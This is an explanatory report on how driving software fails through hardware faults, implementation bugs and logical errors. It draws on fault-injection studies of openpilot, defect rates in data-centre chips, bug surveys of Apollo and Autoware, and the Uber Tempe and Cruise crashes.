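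Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, is a poor measure of how hardware faults affect them. It pools the objects from all images, so high-confidence false detections in a few images can sharply lower it. YOLOv3's score fell from 89.4% to 34.4% when faults corrupted the detections in only about 3% of images. Faster R-CNN's score barely changed, although it missed a large share of the objects in the images that were affected. Qutub and colleagues argue for counting the images with corrupted detections and separately measuring how severe the errors are in each.

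A ghost in a single frame may do no harm, since software that tracks objects across frames can ignore it. Qutub and colleagues also simulated permanent faults during a 126-frame video, and counted a ghost as persistent if it appeared in at least ten of 15 frames, or about half a second. After they rescaled the results to cover all 32 bit positions, 3% of stuck bits in weights and 1.8% in activations produced persistent ghosts.

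### Fault injection and the openpilot experiment

All these experiments use fault injection. Engineers run a system without a fault and record what it does, then repeat the run with a deliberate fault and compare the results. They can put real chips in a neutron beam, simulate a defect in one logic gate, flip a bit in a processor's register, or change a number in the software. The methods that most closely reproduce physical faults are generally the slowest or most expensive, so most studies of neural networks change numbers in software.

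To show whether the car would have crashed, the driving software has to control a simulated car, whose movements determine what the software sees next. A test on stored images can't show this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such simulations in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using the driving simulator CARLA and openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system from comma.ai. With their method, STAFI, they flipped two bits at a time in the network's weights, where the change persisted from frame to frame. Each run lasted up to a minute and started with the car travelling at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The car then met one of four situations: a curve, a lead car slowing for an intersection, a lead car stopping for an obstacle, or another vehicle cutting in.

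Random sampling is a poor way to find dangerous faults in this kind of driving system because there are more than 53 billion possible double bit flips. Zhao and colleagues compared random flips with flips chosen to disturb the car's path. They also compared introducing flips at random moments with introducing them when the car was already vulnerable.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
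|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Selected | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Driving with two random bits flipped was almost indistinguishable from fault-free driving, and choosing when to flip them made no difference. Selecting which bits to flip caused most of the harm, and selecting the moment as well added to it. When both were selected, the first hazard came on average 3.6 seconds after the flip, which is about how long a driver supervising a Level 2 system would have to notice and take over.

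The random flips are the better guide to accidental faults, and the selected ones show roughly how bad an unlucky flip could be. The study does not establish what share of the 53 billion double flips are as dangerous as the selected ones, so the 42.25% and 76% cannot be converted into a risk per mile.

The random runs flipped only sign bits, so they probably make accidental flips look less harmful than they are. As the example of 0.5 shows, flipping the sign bit changes a number far less than flipping the top exponent bit. Two flips at random positions in 32-bit numbers would hit at least one top exponent bit about 6% of the time, so the 0.5% doesn't measure the hazard rate for flips in general.

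The main experiment also used an old version of openpilot, 0.8.9. Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Selected bit flips still led to unsafe following distance in 35% of runs and lane departure in 50%. Both experiments took place in a simulator, and Zhao and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, tested driving software more realistically by running it on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator. This setup captures delays and scheduling problems that an ordinary simulation misses. They injected one, three or five bit flips into the perception, planning or control software. Faults in perception did the least damage and faults in control the most, because control acts directly on the steering and brakes. The pattern was clearest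 in sharp turns and overtaking. Perception may still need substantial protection, because the study only flipped bits in processor registers. A new camera frame can often correct those errors, while the flips in openpilot's weights persisted.

They also simulated a faulty camera link by dropping frames. In tests that engineers had prepared by hand, the car completed 99.6% of vehicle-following runs and 97.1% of overtaking runs when 1% of frames were missing. When 10% were missing, vehicle following fell only to 94.2% but overtaking fell to 54.6%, so the same fault can be much more dangerous in one manoeuvre than in another.

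### Defective chips in data centres

Fault injection shows what faults do, but not how often they occur. The best field evidence comes from data centres, whose operators run enough chips to count rare errors. Mitra and colleagues, mostly at Google, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that the manufacturer's tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. This second rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms and showed no clear improvement in newer generations.

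Researchers measured how often defective chips produce wrong outputs by adding detailed checks to thousands of training jobs on machine-learning accelerators (chips built for neural networks). The checks covered 1% of the running time. Accelerators already known to be defective had a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. This rate is far higher than that of soft errors caused by radiation, and the same chips produced wrong outputs repeatedly.

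The rate applies only to defective chips. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a whole fleet would produce very roughly 900 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or one every 1.1 million chip-hours. This estimate treats the median as an average. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) gives a separate count for graphics processors (GPUs) that were training large language models. Its monitoring system found 18 incidents of silent data corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident every 1.9 million GPU-hours. The two figures are closer than one would expect, since one incident may involve many wrong outputs and each detection method misses some. They still suggest that silent corruption is rare on a typical chip but routine on a few bad ones.

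None of these rates can be applied to cars. A car's computer may use a different chip design, with different factory tests and built-in protection, and it runs a trained network instead of training one. It is also exposed to winter starts, summer heat and vibration, which a data centre avoids. Its rate could therefore be higher or lower. Even if the rate were the same, a wrong output would not necessarily cause a failure on the road. But as in data centres, a car's chip can pass the manufacturer's tests and still give wrong answers without triggering an alarm.

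### What the usual test leaves out

The data-centre results also raise doubts about the usual test, which flips one random bit in one number. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* notes that some methods inject errors in software without reference to any particular hardware, so nobody can say what physical mechanism would produce those errors. A single flip is a reasonable model of a particle hitting a memory cell, but a defect in a processor's logic may cause quite different errors.

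Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated such defects in a data-centre GPU, gate by gate. They fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small programs that do the additions and multiplications neural networks rely on. This took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 combinations of defect and program caused silent data corruption, producing about 600 million wrong values in total.

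Just over half of the wrong values were zero, typically because a defect in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinite or undefined, so software that checks for such values will miss nearly all the errors. Most of the rest were ordinary numbers with one or more bits flipped. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of these, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier research on ordinary processors. Flips were less common in the exponent than in the fraction. Wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory.

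The usual test therefore includes too many enormous numbers, because real logic defects disturb the exponent less often than random flips do. It also includes too few zeros and too few cases in which many related values go wrong together. A single zero among thousands of activations will seldom matter, but defects in the GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of an entire processing block, which could erase a pedestrian from a feature map. Tung and colleagues recommend drawing injected errors from the measured patterns. Their patterns come from permanent faults in small programs, so a test of soft errors in a driving network would need different ones.

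### Defences

Error-correcting memory is the standard protection against soft errors. A common version stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, and each check bit records whether the number of 1s in a certain subset of the data is odd or even. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one it was, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the memory can detect the error but can't locate it, so it would detect the double flips in the openpilot experiment without correcting them. Three or more flips may look like a single flip, in which case the attempted correction makes the corruption worse.

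Memory protection does not catch errors in the processor's logic. If the processor fetches 0.5 and 6 correctly but multiplies them to get 0, the memory will store the 0 with valid check bits. The GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated had error-correcting memory, but the corruptions still occurred. Geissler and colleagues add that designers often protect only selected parts of memory because of the cost.

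Duplicated computation, as in Tesla's two-chip computer, covers logic as well. If the two results disagree, the car can detect that one is wrong but not which. With three processors, it can take a majority vote. Two processors require 100% extra hardware, and three require 200%. Running the calculation twice on one processor saves hardware but takes time. Chen and colleagues give the example of a detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per camera frame when the limit is 33. That leaves room for about 30% extra work, and a second run would take 100%. Re-running can also reveal a permanent defect, unless the defect gives the same wrong answer twice. Mitra and colleagues argue that this seldom happens on a complex chip, because its internal state differs between runs, and that software can vary the second run to make it rarer still. Duplication doesn't detect a bug that both copies share.

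Because a defective chip keeps producing errors, engineers can also test for the defect itself. Some chips can run stored test patterns on their own circuits between jobs. Mitra and colleagues cite a design that adds 1% to chip area and 1% to power use, and reduces speed by 3%. A car could run such a test every time it starts. The test would not find soft errors, which leave no trace in the circuit, and it could miss an intermittent defect that appears only when the chip is hot.

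Another approach is to limit the size of errors rather than prevent them. Chen and colleagues called their version Ranger. Before deployment, they ran the network on about 20% of its training data and recorded the largest value that each activation layer produced. In use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that maximum and applies the same limit to pooling and some other operations that follow. For example, if the limit after an activation layer is 10 and a fault changes a pooled value from 2 to 1,026, Ranger passes on 10. That value is still wrong, but the network can probably tolerate it.

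In tests, Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong output from 14.92% to 0.44% for six image classifiers, and from an average of 23.76% to 2.49% for two steering networks. It added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy. Of the steering networks, comma.ai's improved much more, from 24.98% to 0.49%, while Nvidia's Dave improved only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave produced its steering angle in radians through a final function that could turn a small input error into a large output error, and a version retrained to use degrees did better. The tests assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, and they excluded faults in the processor's control logic and in each network's last layer.

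Geissler and colleagues later used the same limits to detect faults, raising an alarm whenever an activation went out of range. For single bit flips in weights, the alarm caught more than 99% of the faults that caused silent misclassifications, and more than 99% of its alarms were correct. For bit flips in activations, it still caught nearly all such faults but gave more false alarms.

These results are impressive for the injected faults, which were mostly bit flips that produce enormous values. But about half of the wrong values that Tung and colleagues found were zeros, which range limits would not catch because zero is always within range after ReLU. Many of the others were plausible numbers too. Range limits are a low-overhead second defence against bit flips, but there is little reason to expect them to work as well against defective logic.

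ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for the failures that remain after all these measures. The strictest, according to Chen and colleagues, is 10 FIT, or ten failures in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would then have about four such failures a year. Suppose that a network's memory suffers one flip every 7,000 hours, in line with the 10%-a-month estimate, and that 3% of flips corrupt the list of detected objects. There would be about 4,300 corruptions per billion hours. If every one led to a failure, which is pessimistic, the defences would have to stop 99.8% of them to meet the target. The 97% reduction that Chen and colleagues report for Ranger would leave about 130. Memory that corrects every single flip would meet the target easily, but only for this kind of fault.

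The calculation is much harder for defective logic because nobody has a reliable fault rate to start from. When Google returned suspect chips to their manufacturers for analysis, the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of cases. Some of those chips may have been sound, but counting only confirmed defects would probably underestimate the rate.

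## Implementation bugs

An implementation bug, unlike a logical error, is a difference between what developers intended and what their code, configuration or training set-up does. While a defective chip affects one car, a bug affects every car running the same software version, and all of them will misbehave under the same conditions.

Many bugs are in ordinary code, such as the planner's. Others are in the machine-learning part of the system, which includes the programs and data used to train a network and the code that prepares the network's input while the car is driving.

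### From a line of code to a collision

Suppose a car 4.8 metres long approaches a stationary van at 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second. Perception measures distances from the centre of the car and puts the van 12 metres away. The front bumper is 2.4 metres ahead of the centre, so the real gap is 9.6 metres. The planner should stop the car two metres short of the van, but its programmer assumed that perception measured from the bumper, and wrote

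braking distance = reported distance − 2.

The result is 10 metres, but the correct figure is 12 − 2.4 − 2 = 7.6 metres. Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which for 10 metres is about 4 metres per second squared. Control applies exactly this deceleration. When the bumper reaches the van, the car still has 0.4 metres of its planned braking distance left, and its speed is √(2 × 4 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 metres per second, or 4 mph. The planner may make a new plan every 50 milliseconds, but each plan contains the same error and puts the stopping point 40 centimetres beyond the back of the van.

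Both components would pass if engineers tested them separately. The perception system's distance of 12 metres is correct when measured from the centre of the car, and the planner would stop in the right place if it received distances measured from the bumper. A margin of three metres instead of two would also have hidden the bug, because the car would have stopped 60 centimetres from the van. Perhaps nobody would have noticed until someone reduced the margin.

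*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes an implementation bug in Autoware. The perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner did not account for the car's size when checking whether the path was clear. On a turn, the edge of the bumper hit a stationary obstacle that partly blocked the junction.

### What developers repair in open-source systems

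To find out which bugs are common, Garcia and colleagues searched the public repositories of Apollo and Autoware for accepted changes, up to July 2019, whose titles or tags contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "error". Two researchers independently examined each change's code and discussion. They identified 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, and sorted them by root cause, symptom and component.

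| Root cause | Bugs | Bugs that directly affected driving |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation of an algorithm | 139 | 70 |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 | 5 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | 0 |
| Wrong assignment or starting value | 47 | 17 |
| Wrong condition | 30 | 17 |
| Wrong numerical calculation | 29 | 14 |
| Missing check | 20 | 9 |
| All other causes | 49 | 8 |

Incorrect algorithms (27.86% of the bugs) and incorrect configuration (27.25%) were almost equally common, but half of the algorithm bugs directly affected driving, compared with five of the configuration bugs. Most configuration bugs stopped developers from building or installing the software, so no car would have driven with them. Algorithm bugs were also harder to repair. Fixing one involved an average of 104 lines of code, while fixing a wrong assignment or condition typically took 20 or fewer.

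Altogether, 140 bugs (28.06%) directly affected driving, most often the car's speed, path or lane position. The share would be 38% if build errors and documentation mistakes were not counted as bugs.

Planning had 135 bugs and perception had 83. Planning also accounted for 90 of the 140 driving bugs, but Garcia and colleagues note that research on testing individual components had concentrated on object detection.

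The researchers counted only five bugs, or 1%, as safety or security issues. This is a minimum, because they counted a bug only if its report clearly described it that way. In one Autoware report, steering became unstable at the end of a planned route, which sounds dangerous whether or not it was labelled a safety problem. Another 53 bugs crashed some of the software, and the reports rarely included what a moving car would have done next.

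*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects, up to November 2023, by what developers had changed. Refinements to path and speed planning made up 22.9% of the repair patterns, corrections to how data passes through the program 13.6%, and configuration changes 7.3%. Among repairs specific to driving, developers most often changed how the car avoids obstacles (98 times), stops or parks (88), controls its speed (76) and changes lanes (60).

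Some repairs were tiny. One piece of code was supposed to delete the signals in the latest perception message if that message was too old. It deleted the signals from an external source instead, so the outdated perception data stayed in use. The developers fixed the bug by changing one variable name.

Algorithm bugs made up about two-thirds of the bugs in the later study and 28% in the earlier one. The difference doesn't show that algorithms became buggier. Chen and colleagues included only repairs that changed a single file, which keeps each repair separate but probably undercounts mismatches between components. Three-quarters of their fixes came from Autoware, where planning refinements made up 27.3% of repair patterns, compared with 9.2% in Apollo. Their planning category also includes better lane-changing strategies, some of which may have improved on a design that the old code implemented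 correctly.

Openpilot, the Level 2 system in the bit-flip experiments, has a different distribution of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an earlier study that found 235 bugs in openpilot's code changes and in problem reports from users and developers. The largest group, 31.48%, concerned the interface with different car models, and 25.95% concerned planning and control. Openpilot supports more than 120 car models, so it has many more interfaces where bugs can occur than a system built for one vehicle.

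### Bugs in the machine-learning part

A network can behave wrongly even if the code that builds it is correct, because its behaviour also depends on how developers trained it. Some bugs are obvious. Networks process data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. If a layer expects a 5 × 10 tensor and receives a 5 × 5 one, the program usually stops with an error. But if a developer accidentally swaps the rows and columns of a 5 × 5 tensor, its shape stays the same and the program continues with the numbers in the wrong places.

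Preprocessing, the preparation of data before it enters the network, can also go wrong without producing an error. Suppose the training program stores the colours of each pixel in the order red, green, blue, but the car's software supplies blue, green, red. Nothing crashes, because the image has the right shape and every value is in the normal range, but a red stop sign reaches the network as a blue one. The network may still recognize many signs by their outline and lettering, so its accuracy falls but does not collapse. Either order would work if both programs used it, because the network would learn from images in that order.

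Training can also hide a bug in the loss function, because it adjusts the weights to reduce whatever loss the developers coded. Suppose they want to penalize a missed pedestrian ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With the intended loss, the best policy is to report a pedestrian whenever the probability of one is above 1/11, or about 9%. If someone applies the factor of ten to false alarms by mistake, the threshold becomes 10/11, or about 91%. Training runs normally and the loss falls, but the network learns not to report pedestrians unless the evidence is very strong.

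Faulty labels have a similar effect. If a labelling tool attaches each box to the next camera frame, the boxes trail slightly behind people who are walking, and the network learns to put them there. If the same tool labelled the test images, the network will score well for repeating the error.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, compiled a list of such faults. They read 1,059 code changes, problem reports and posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The result was 92 types of fault, covering a network's structure, its inputs, its training, its use of graphics processors and its calls to software libraries. (They use "fault" broadly enough to include a shortage of training data, which need not involve any mistake in carrying out a plan.)

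Silent faults were far more prominent in the interviews than in the written sources. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the written sources, while wrong tensor shapes came up five times in the interviews and 21 times in the written sources. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that people rarely post about training problems because forum users usually can't solve them. One interviewee had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

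They then surveyed 21 other developers. The last two columns below give percentages of those who had encountered the fault.

| Fault | Had encountered it | Rated it critical | Said it took high effort to find and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (amount, quality, labels) | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Preprocessing | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 21% | 0% |

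With so few respondents, one person can change a figure by five percentage points or more. Still, the difference between the figures for training data and tensor shapes is too large to dismiss, and it fits the explanation that an error message makes a bug much easier to find.

### The missing right answer

Many parts of a driving system lack a complete test oracle, which is a means of judging whether a result is correct. An engineer can test a function that converts miles to kilometres by working out the correct result and comparing. But a planner can choose among many acceptable paths around a parked van, so a path that differs from the expected one isn't necessarily wrong. For a network, labelled images provide correct answers only for the scenes that someone has labelled. An accuracy of 92% doesn't reveal a bug either, because nobody knows whether the network would have scored higher without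 it.

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that faults are also hard to trace because each component runs hundreds or thousands of times during a simulated drive, and its outputs affect what the sensors detect next. A planner that runs every 50 milliseconds makes 1,200 plans in a minute. If the car hits a kerb at the end, the engineer knows that the drive failed but not which plans were wrong. One common debugging method is to look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones, but it is of limited use here because much of the same code runs repeatedly in both.

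### How engineers look for bugs

In code review, another developer reads a change before the project accepts it. A careful reviewer might spot the wrong variable name in the signal code. The mistaken braking distance is harder to catch, because the line looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows the point from which the perception system measures distance. Programmers can reduce this risk by recording units and reference points in the code, so that the software won't build if someone combines distances measured from different places.

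Fuzzing is a form of testing in which a program generates many inputs and keeps altering the most promising ones. Kim and colleagues built a tool called DriveFuzz that does this with drives in the CARLA simulator. Starting from a map and a route, it adds and changes vehicles, pedestrians, weather and slippery patches of road. (Engineers can use similar searches to find rare scenes.) DriveFuzz doesn't need to know the correct path. It counts a drive as a failure if the car collides with something, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. If none of these happens, it gives the drive a score:

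score = −(*A* + *B* + *T* + *O* + *U* + *c*/*m*).

*A*, *B* and *T* count hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. *O* and *U* count oversteer and understeer, when the car turns more or less than the driver steers. *m* is the smallest distance to another road user, and *c* is a weight that the tester sets. If *c* is 1 and distances are in metres, a drive with three hard stops and a near miss at half a metre scores −5. A smooth drive that gets no closer than five metres to anyone scores −0.2. DriveFuzz would continue with the first drive, because a small change might turn the near miss into a collision.

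The tool found 33 new bugs, of which 17 were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (the driving system built into CARLA) and three in CARLA itself. Of the 30 bugs in the driving systems, 17 were in planning. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited indefinitely for them to turn green. Autoware mistook the flat road at the bottom of a steep hill for an obstacle and stopped permanently. It also drove over kerbs on sharp right turns because a configuration value made the controller aim too far ahead.

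Six of the 30 were missing features. Neither system tried to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind, even when its sensors had detected the vehicle. If the developers never intended the car to react, this is a gap in the specification rather than an implementation bug.

DriveFuzz can miss a wrong value that has no visible effect on the car's driving, and its results depend on the simulator. One CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a valid lane, so a car that followed the map got stuck even though its driving software wasn't at fault. The tool also doesn't locate the bug, so Kim and colleagues had to replay the recorded messages between components and check by hand whether the sensors, perception, planning and control had each worked correctly.

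Engineers also use replay to check new versions of software. The company behind openpilot, comma, keeps ten devices running the latest version on recorded routes, which can reveal software crashes and unexpected changes in output. Like a test on stored images, though, replay can't show whether the car would have collided with something, because the recording stays the same whatever the software does.

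Some debugging tools use simulation to narrow down the cause of a failure. They may remove other road users from a failed drive until only those needed to cause the failure remain, or change one component's output and see whether the car still fails. Research on such tools is sparse. Shaw and colleagues screened 2,000 search results and found 15 relevant papers, six of which tested a method with real-world data or in a real-world setting. Their review excluded end-to-end systems, which are harder to inspect.

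Newer tools use AI agents to diagnose failures. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) tests one on 12 past incidents involving the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several agents separately study the vehicle's recording and the code, each using a different method. The tool then ranks their explanations, partly by how many agents reached the same one. Only one agent sees what the person who reported the incident thought had caused it, because a wrong theory can mislead the whole investigation.

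In one of the incidents, a truck failed in some runs to stop at a ramp edge that stood for a forbidden drop-off. The software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software missed the edge. The person who reported the incident had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent followed that theory and missed the bug. The group of agents found it but ranked the correct explanation third.

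Another bug appeared in a rollover test. A truck was dumping its load on a slope when a check on its roll angle stopped it. After a remote restart, the software created a new copy of the check, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out. The truck finished dumping its load before then, although it was leaning as far as before.

The group of agents put the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with eight for the single agent, but that difference could be chance. The group's median cost was $8.69 per incident, versus $0.94 for the single agent. Explaining the failure was harder than finding the file. One Volvo engineer accepted a top-three explanation in nine cases, but another did so in only four. Like replay after a crash, this kind of analysis starts only once something has failed, so it can't find dormant bugs.

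### Open-source projects and commercial fleets

Most of the evidence on how common different bugs are comes from open-source projects, and Chen and colleagues caution that companies with private code may have different bugs because they develop software differently. Zampetti (2022) covers a wider range of systems, including drones and robots, but its 1,151 issues also come from open-source projects, 14 in all. Volunteers install Apollo and Autoware on many kinds of computer, which probably increases the number of configuration bugs. A robotaxi company that controls its own computers and uses one or two vehicle models should have fewer configuration bugs, and fewer interface bugs like openpilot's. It may have problems that public projects rarely encounter, such as keeping thousands of cars on compatible software and maps.

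The Volvo incidents come from private commercial code, but the researchers chose them for variety, so they don't show which bugs are most common. Repair counts are also limited as a guide to risk because they include bugs that developers fixed before any car used the code and leave out bugs that nobody has found. None of these studies gives a rate of dangerous bugs per mile.

The repository studies also describe modular systems, in which people write much of the planning code by hand. An end-to-end model learns much of what that code does, so mistakes in data, labels and loss functions would matter more. Public repositories record these bugs least well.

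## Logical errors

In the narrow sense, which excludes bugs, a logical error is a rule, priority or assumption that produces unsafe behaviour even though the system follows it as designed. Programmers often use "logic error" more broadly, for any bug that makes a program give a wrong result without crashing. Other writers use it for a badly designed algorithm or a situation that a specification leaves out.

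A perfect check of the code against its specification would find a coding error but not a logical one. The planner with the wrong braking distance would fail, because its specification required a stop two metres short of the van. A planner that treats the hidden space behind a van as empty would pass, provided nobody had specified anything else. More testing against the specification won't reveal a logical error, because the tests contain the same mistake. To repair one, engineers have to change what they want the car to do before they change the code.

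The test is only as reliable as the specification. Suppose developers agreed in a meeting that the car should yield to vehicles from the side but never wrote it down. A car that doesn't yield would pass the test but contradict their intentions, so it is fairer to call the failure a bug. Outsiders seldom know what a company's developers intended, so they often have to infer the class of failure from how the company describes the repair.

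### What the specification leaves out

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's inability to pick out a dark coat at night. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, and most logical errors are of this second kind.

*What's Really Different with AI?* gives one example, the omission of hidden areas. The paper starts from the dangerous behaviour of the whole car, in this case passing parked vehicles too fast to brake in time. Analysts can therefore find the omission without knowing whether a network or hand-written code will do the driving.

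Filling the gap is harder than finding it. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop within *d* metres, its speed *v* has to satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*²/12 ≤ *d*.

If a pedestrian might step out 12 metres ahead, the car can travel at no more than about 9.4 metres per second (21 mph) and still stop in time. At 6 metres the limit is 13 mph, and at 2 metres it is 6 mph. A pedestrian could step out at any of these distances, so a car that allowed for every case would have to pass every parked van very slowly. The specification therefore needs an assumption about how pedestrians can reasonably be expected to behave, and perhaps a different one beside a school at drop-off time. Such an assumption can be a logical error even if most engineers would have accepted it before someone was hurt.

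### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test car had several such assumptions built in. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the 2018 crash in 2019. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system then kept changing its label for her.

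| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
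| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its past positions) and from a goal that depended on its label, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. For about four seconds, it did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

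The design also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. According to the NTSB, the software could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her measured speed if it had continuously recognized her as a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that Herzberg was in the car's path and that there was no longer room to steer around her. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because the system raised false alarms. The delay allowed time for the software to confirm the hazard or for the safety driver to take over. Afterward, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg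 at about 39 mph.

The delay made little difference, because the car no longer had time to stop. The system's limits let braking increase by 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7, so a stop from 44 mph would have taken about 41 metres. At that speed, the car covered 41 metres in 2.1 seconds. Without the delay, it would have started braking with 1.2 seconds left and still hit her at roughly 35 mph. The earlier predictions did more harm, because they used up the time in which the car could have stopped.

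The changing labels were a performance insufficiency, since the system was not designed to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The logical errors were the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, the missing goal, the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard only to soften an impact. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Her inattention was a human failure, but the design also assumed that she would notice a hazard and react within a second.

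Labels change routinely in any system that reclassifies objects many times a second, so a prediction rule that works only while an object's label stays the same is unsafe, however accurate the network is on average. Perception was therefore not the only fault, although steadier labels would have made the discarded history harmless. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

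### The Cruise taxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The taxi then followed a dangerous rule and tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

In the recall report it filed the next month, Cruise said its software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over out of traffic. That response makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, found that the system had also failed to keep track of the pedestrian's location.

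Another driver caused the first collision. The car lost track of the pedestrian and misjudged the impact, which were both performance insufficiencies. It pulled over as designed. The logical error was in the conditions for pulling over, which allowed the car to move based on one judgement about the impact even though a person who had just been in front of it was unaccounted for.

The repair depends on which explanation engineers accept. Cruise could argue that only detection failed, since the taxi would have stayed still if it had judged the crash correctly, and the repair would then be a better impact detector. If the rule is to blame, engineers will forbid the car to move until it has located everyone who was close to it, which protects the pedestrian even when the new detector is wrong. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

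### Between perception and planning

In both crashes, one component passed uncertain information to the next, which used it as if it were certain. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found the same problem in openpilot. They ran the software in the CARLA simulator on a stretch of motorway with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other vehicles' behaviour. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the car crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a collision at its current closing speed.

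About one run in 10,000 failed. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). Measuring such rare failures takes a great many random runs, so the researchers also used a search that repeatedly kept the most dangerous runs and varied them slightly, and they corrected the estimated failure rate for this bias towards dangerous runs. Combined with a model trained on the failures it found, the search needed about a hundredth as many runs as random sampling for the same precision.

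The failures fell into four groups, according to whether the car faced sun or rain and whether the vehicles' speeds differed a little or a lot. During a crash in low sun, openpilot's internal output showed that the planner had given too little weight to uncertainty, although perception had at first seemed to be at fault. The perception system had correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position had moved forward. The planner calculated a path that would have been safe if the estimate had been right, and openpilot accelerated into the other car.

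Suppose the perception system first estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, give or take 1. Then the sun shines into the camera, and the estimate changes to 30 metres, give or take 10. A planner that uses only the best estimate speeds up because the gap seems to have grown by 10 metres. A more cautious planner might subtract twice the uncertainty from each estimate. It would calculate that the gap had shrunk from 18 metres to 10, and it would brake.

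Norden and colleagues stress that neither component failed catastrophically, and that engineers who examined either one alone could not have found the problem. Under the definition of a logical error, the fault is the assumption, made where the two components meet, that a best estimate is good enough to plan with. Conrad and Schildbach avoid this assumption by giving their motorway planner a range for each object's speed and a box for its possible positions. They make other assumptions instead, since their planner may take the map as fully accurate and the predictions as reliable. Someone has to check that the components supplying the map and the predictions can meet those requirements.

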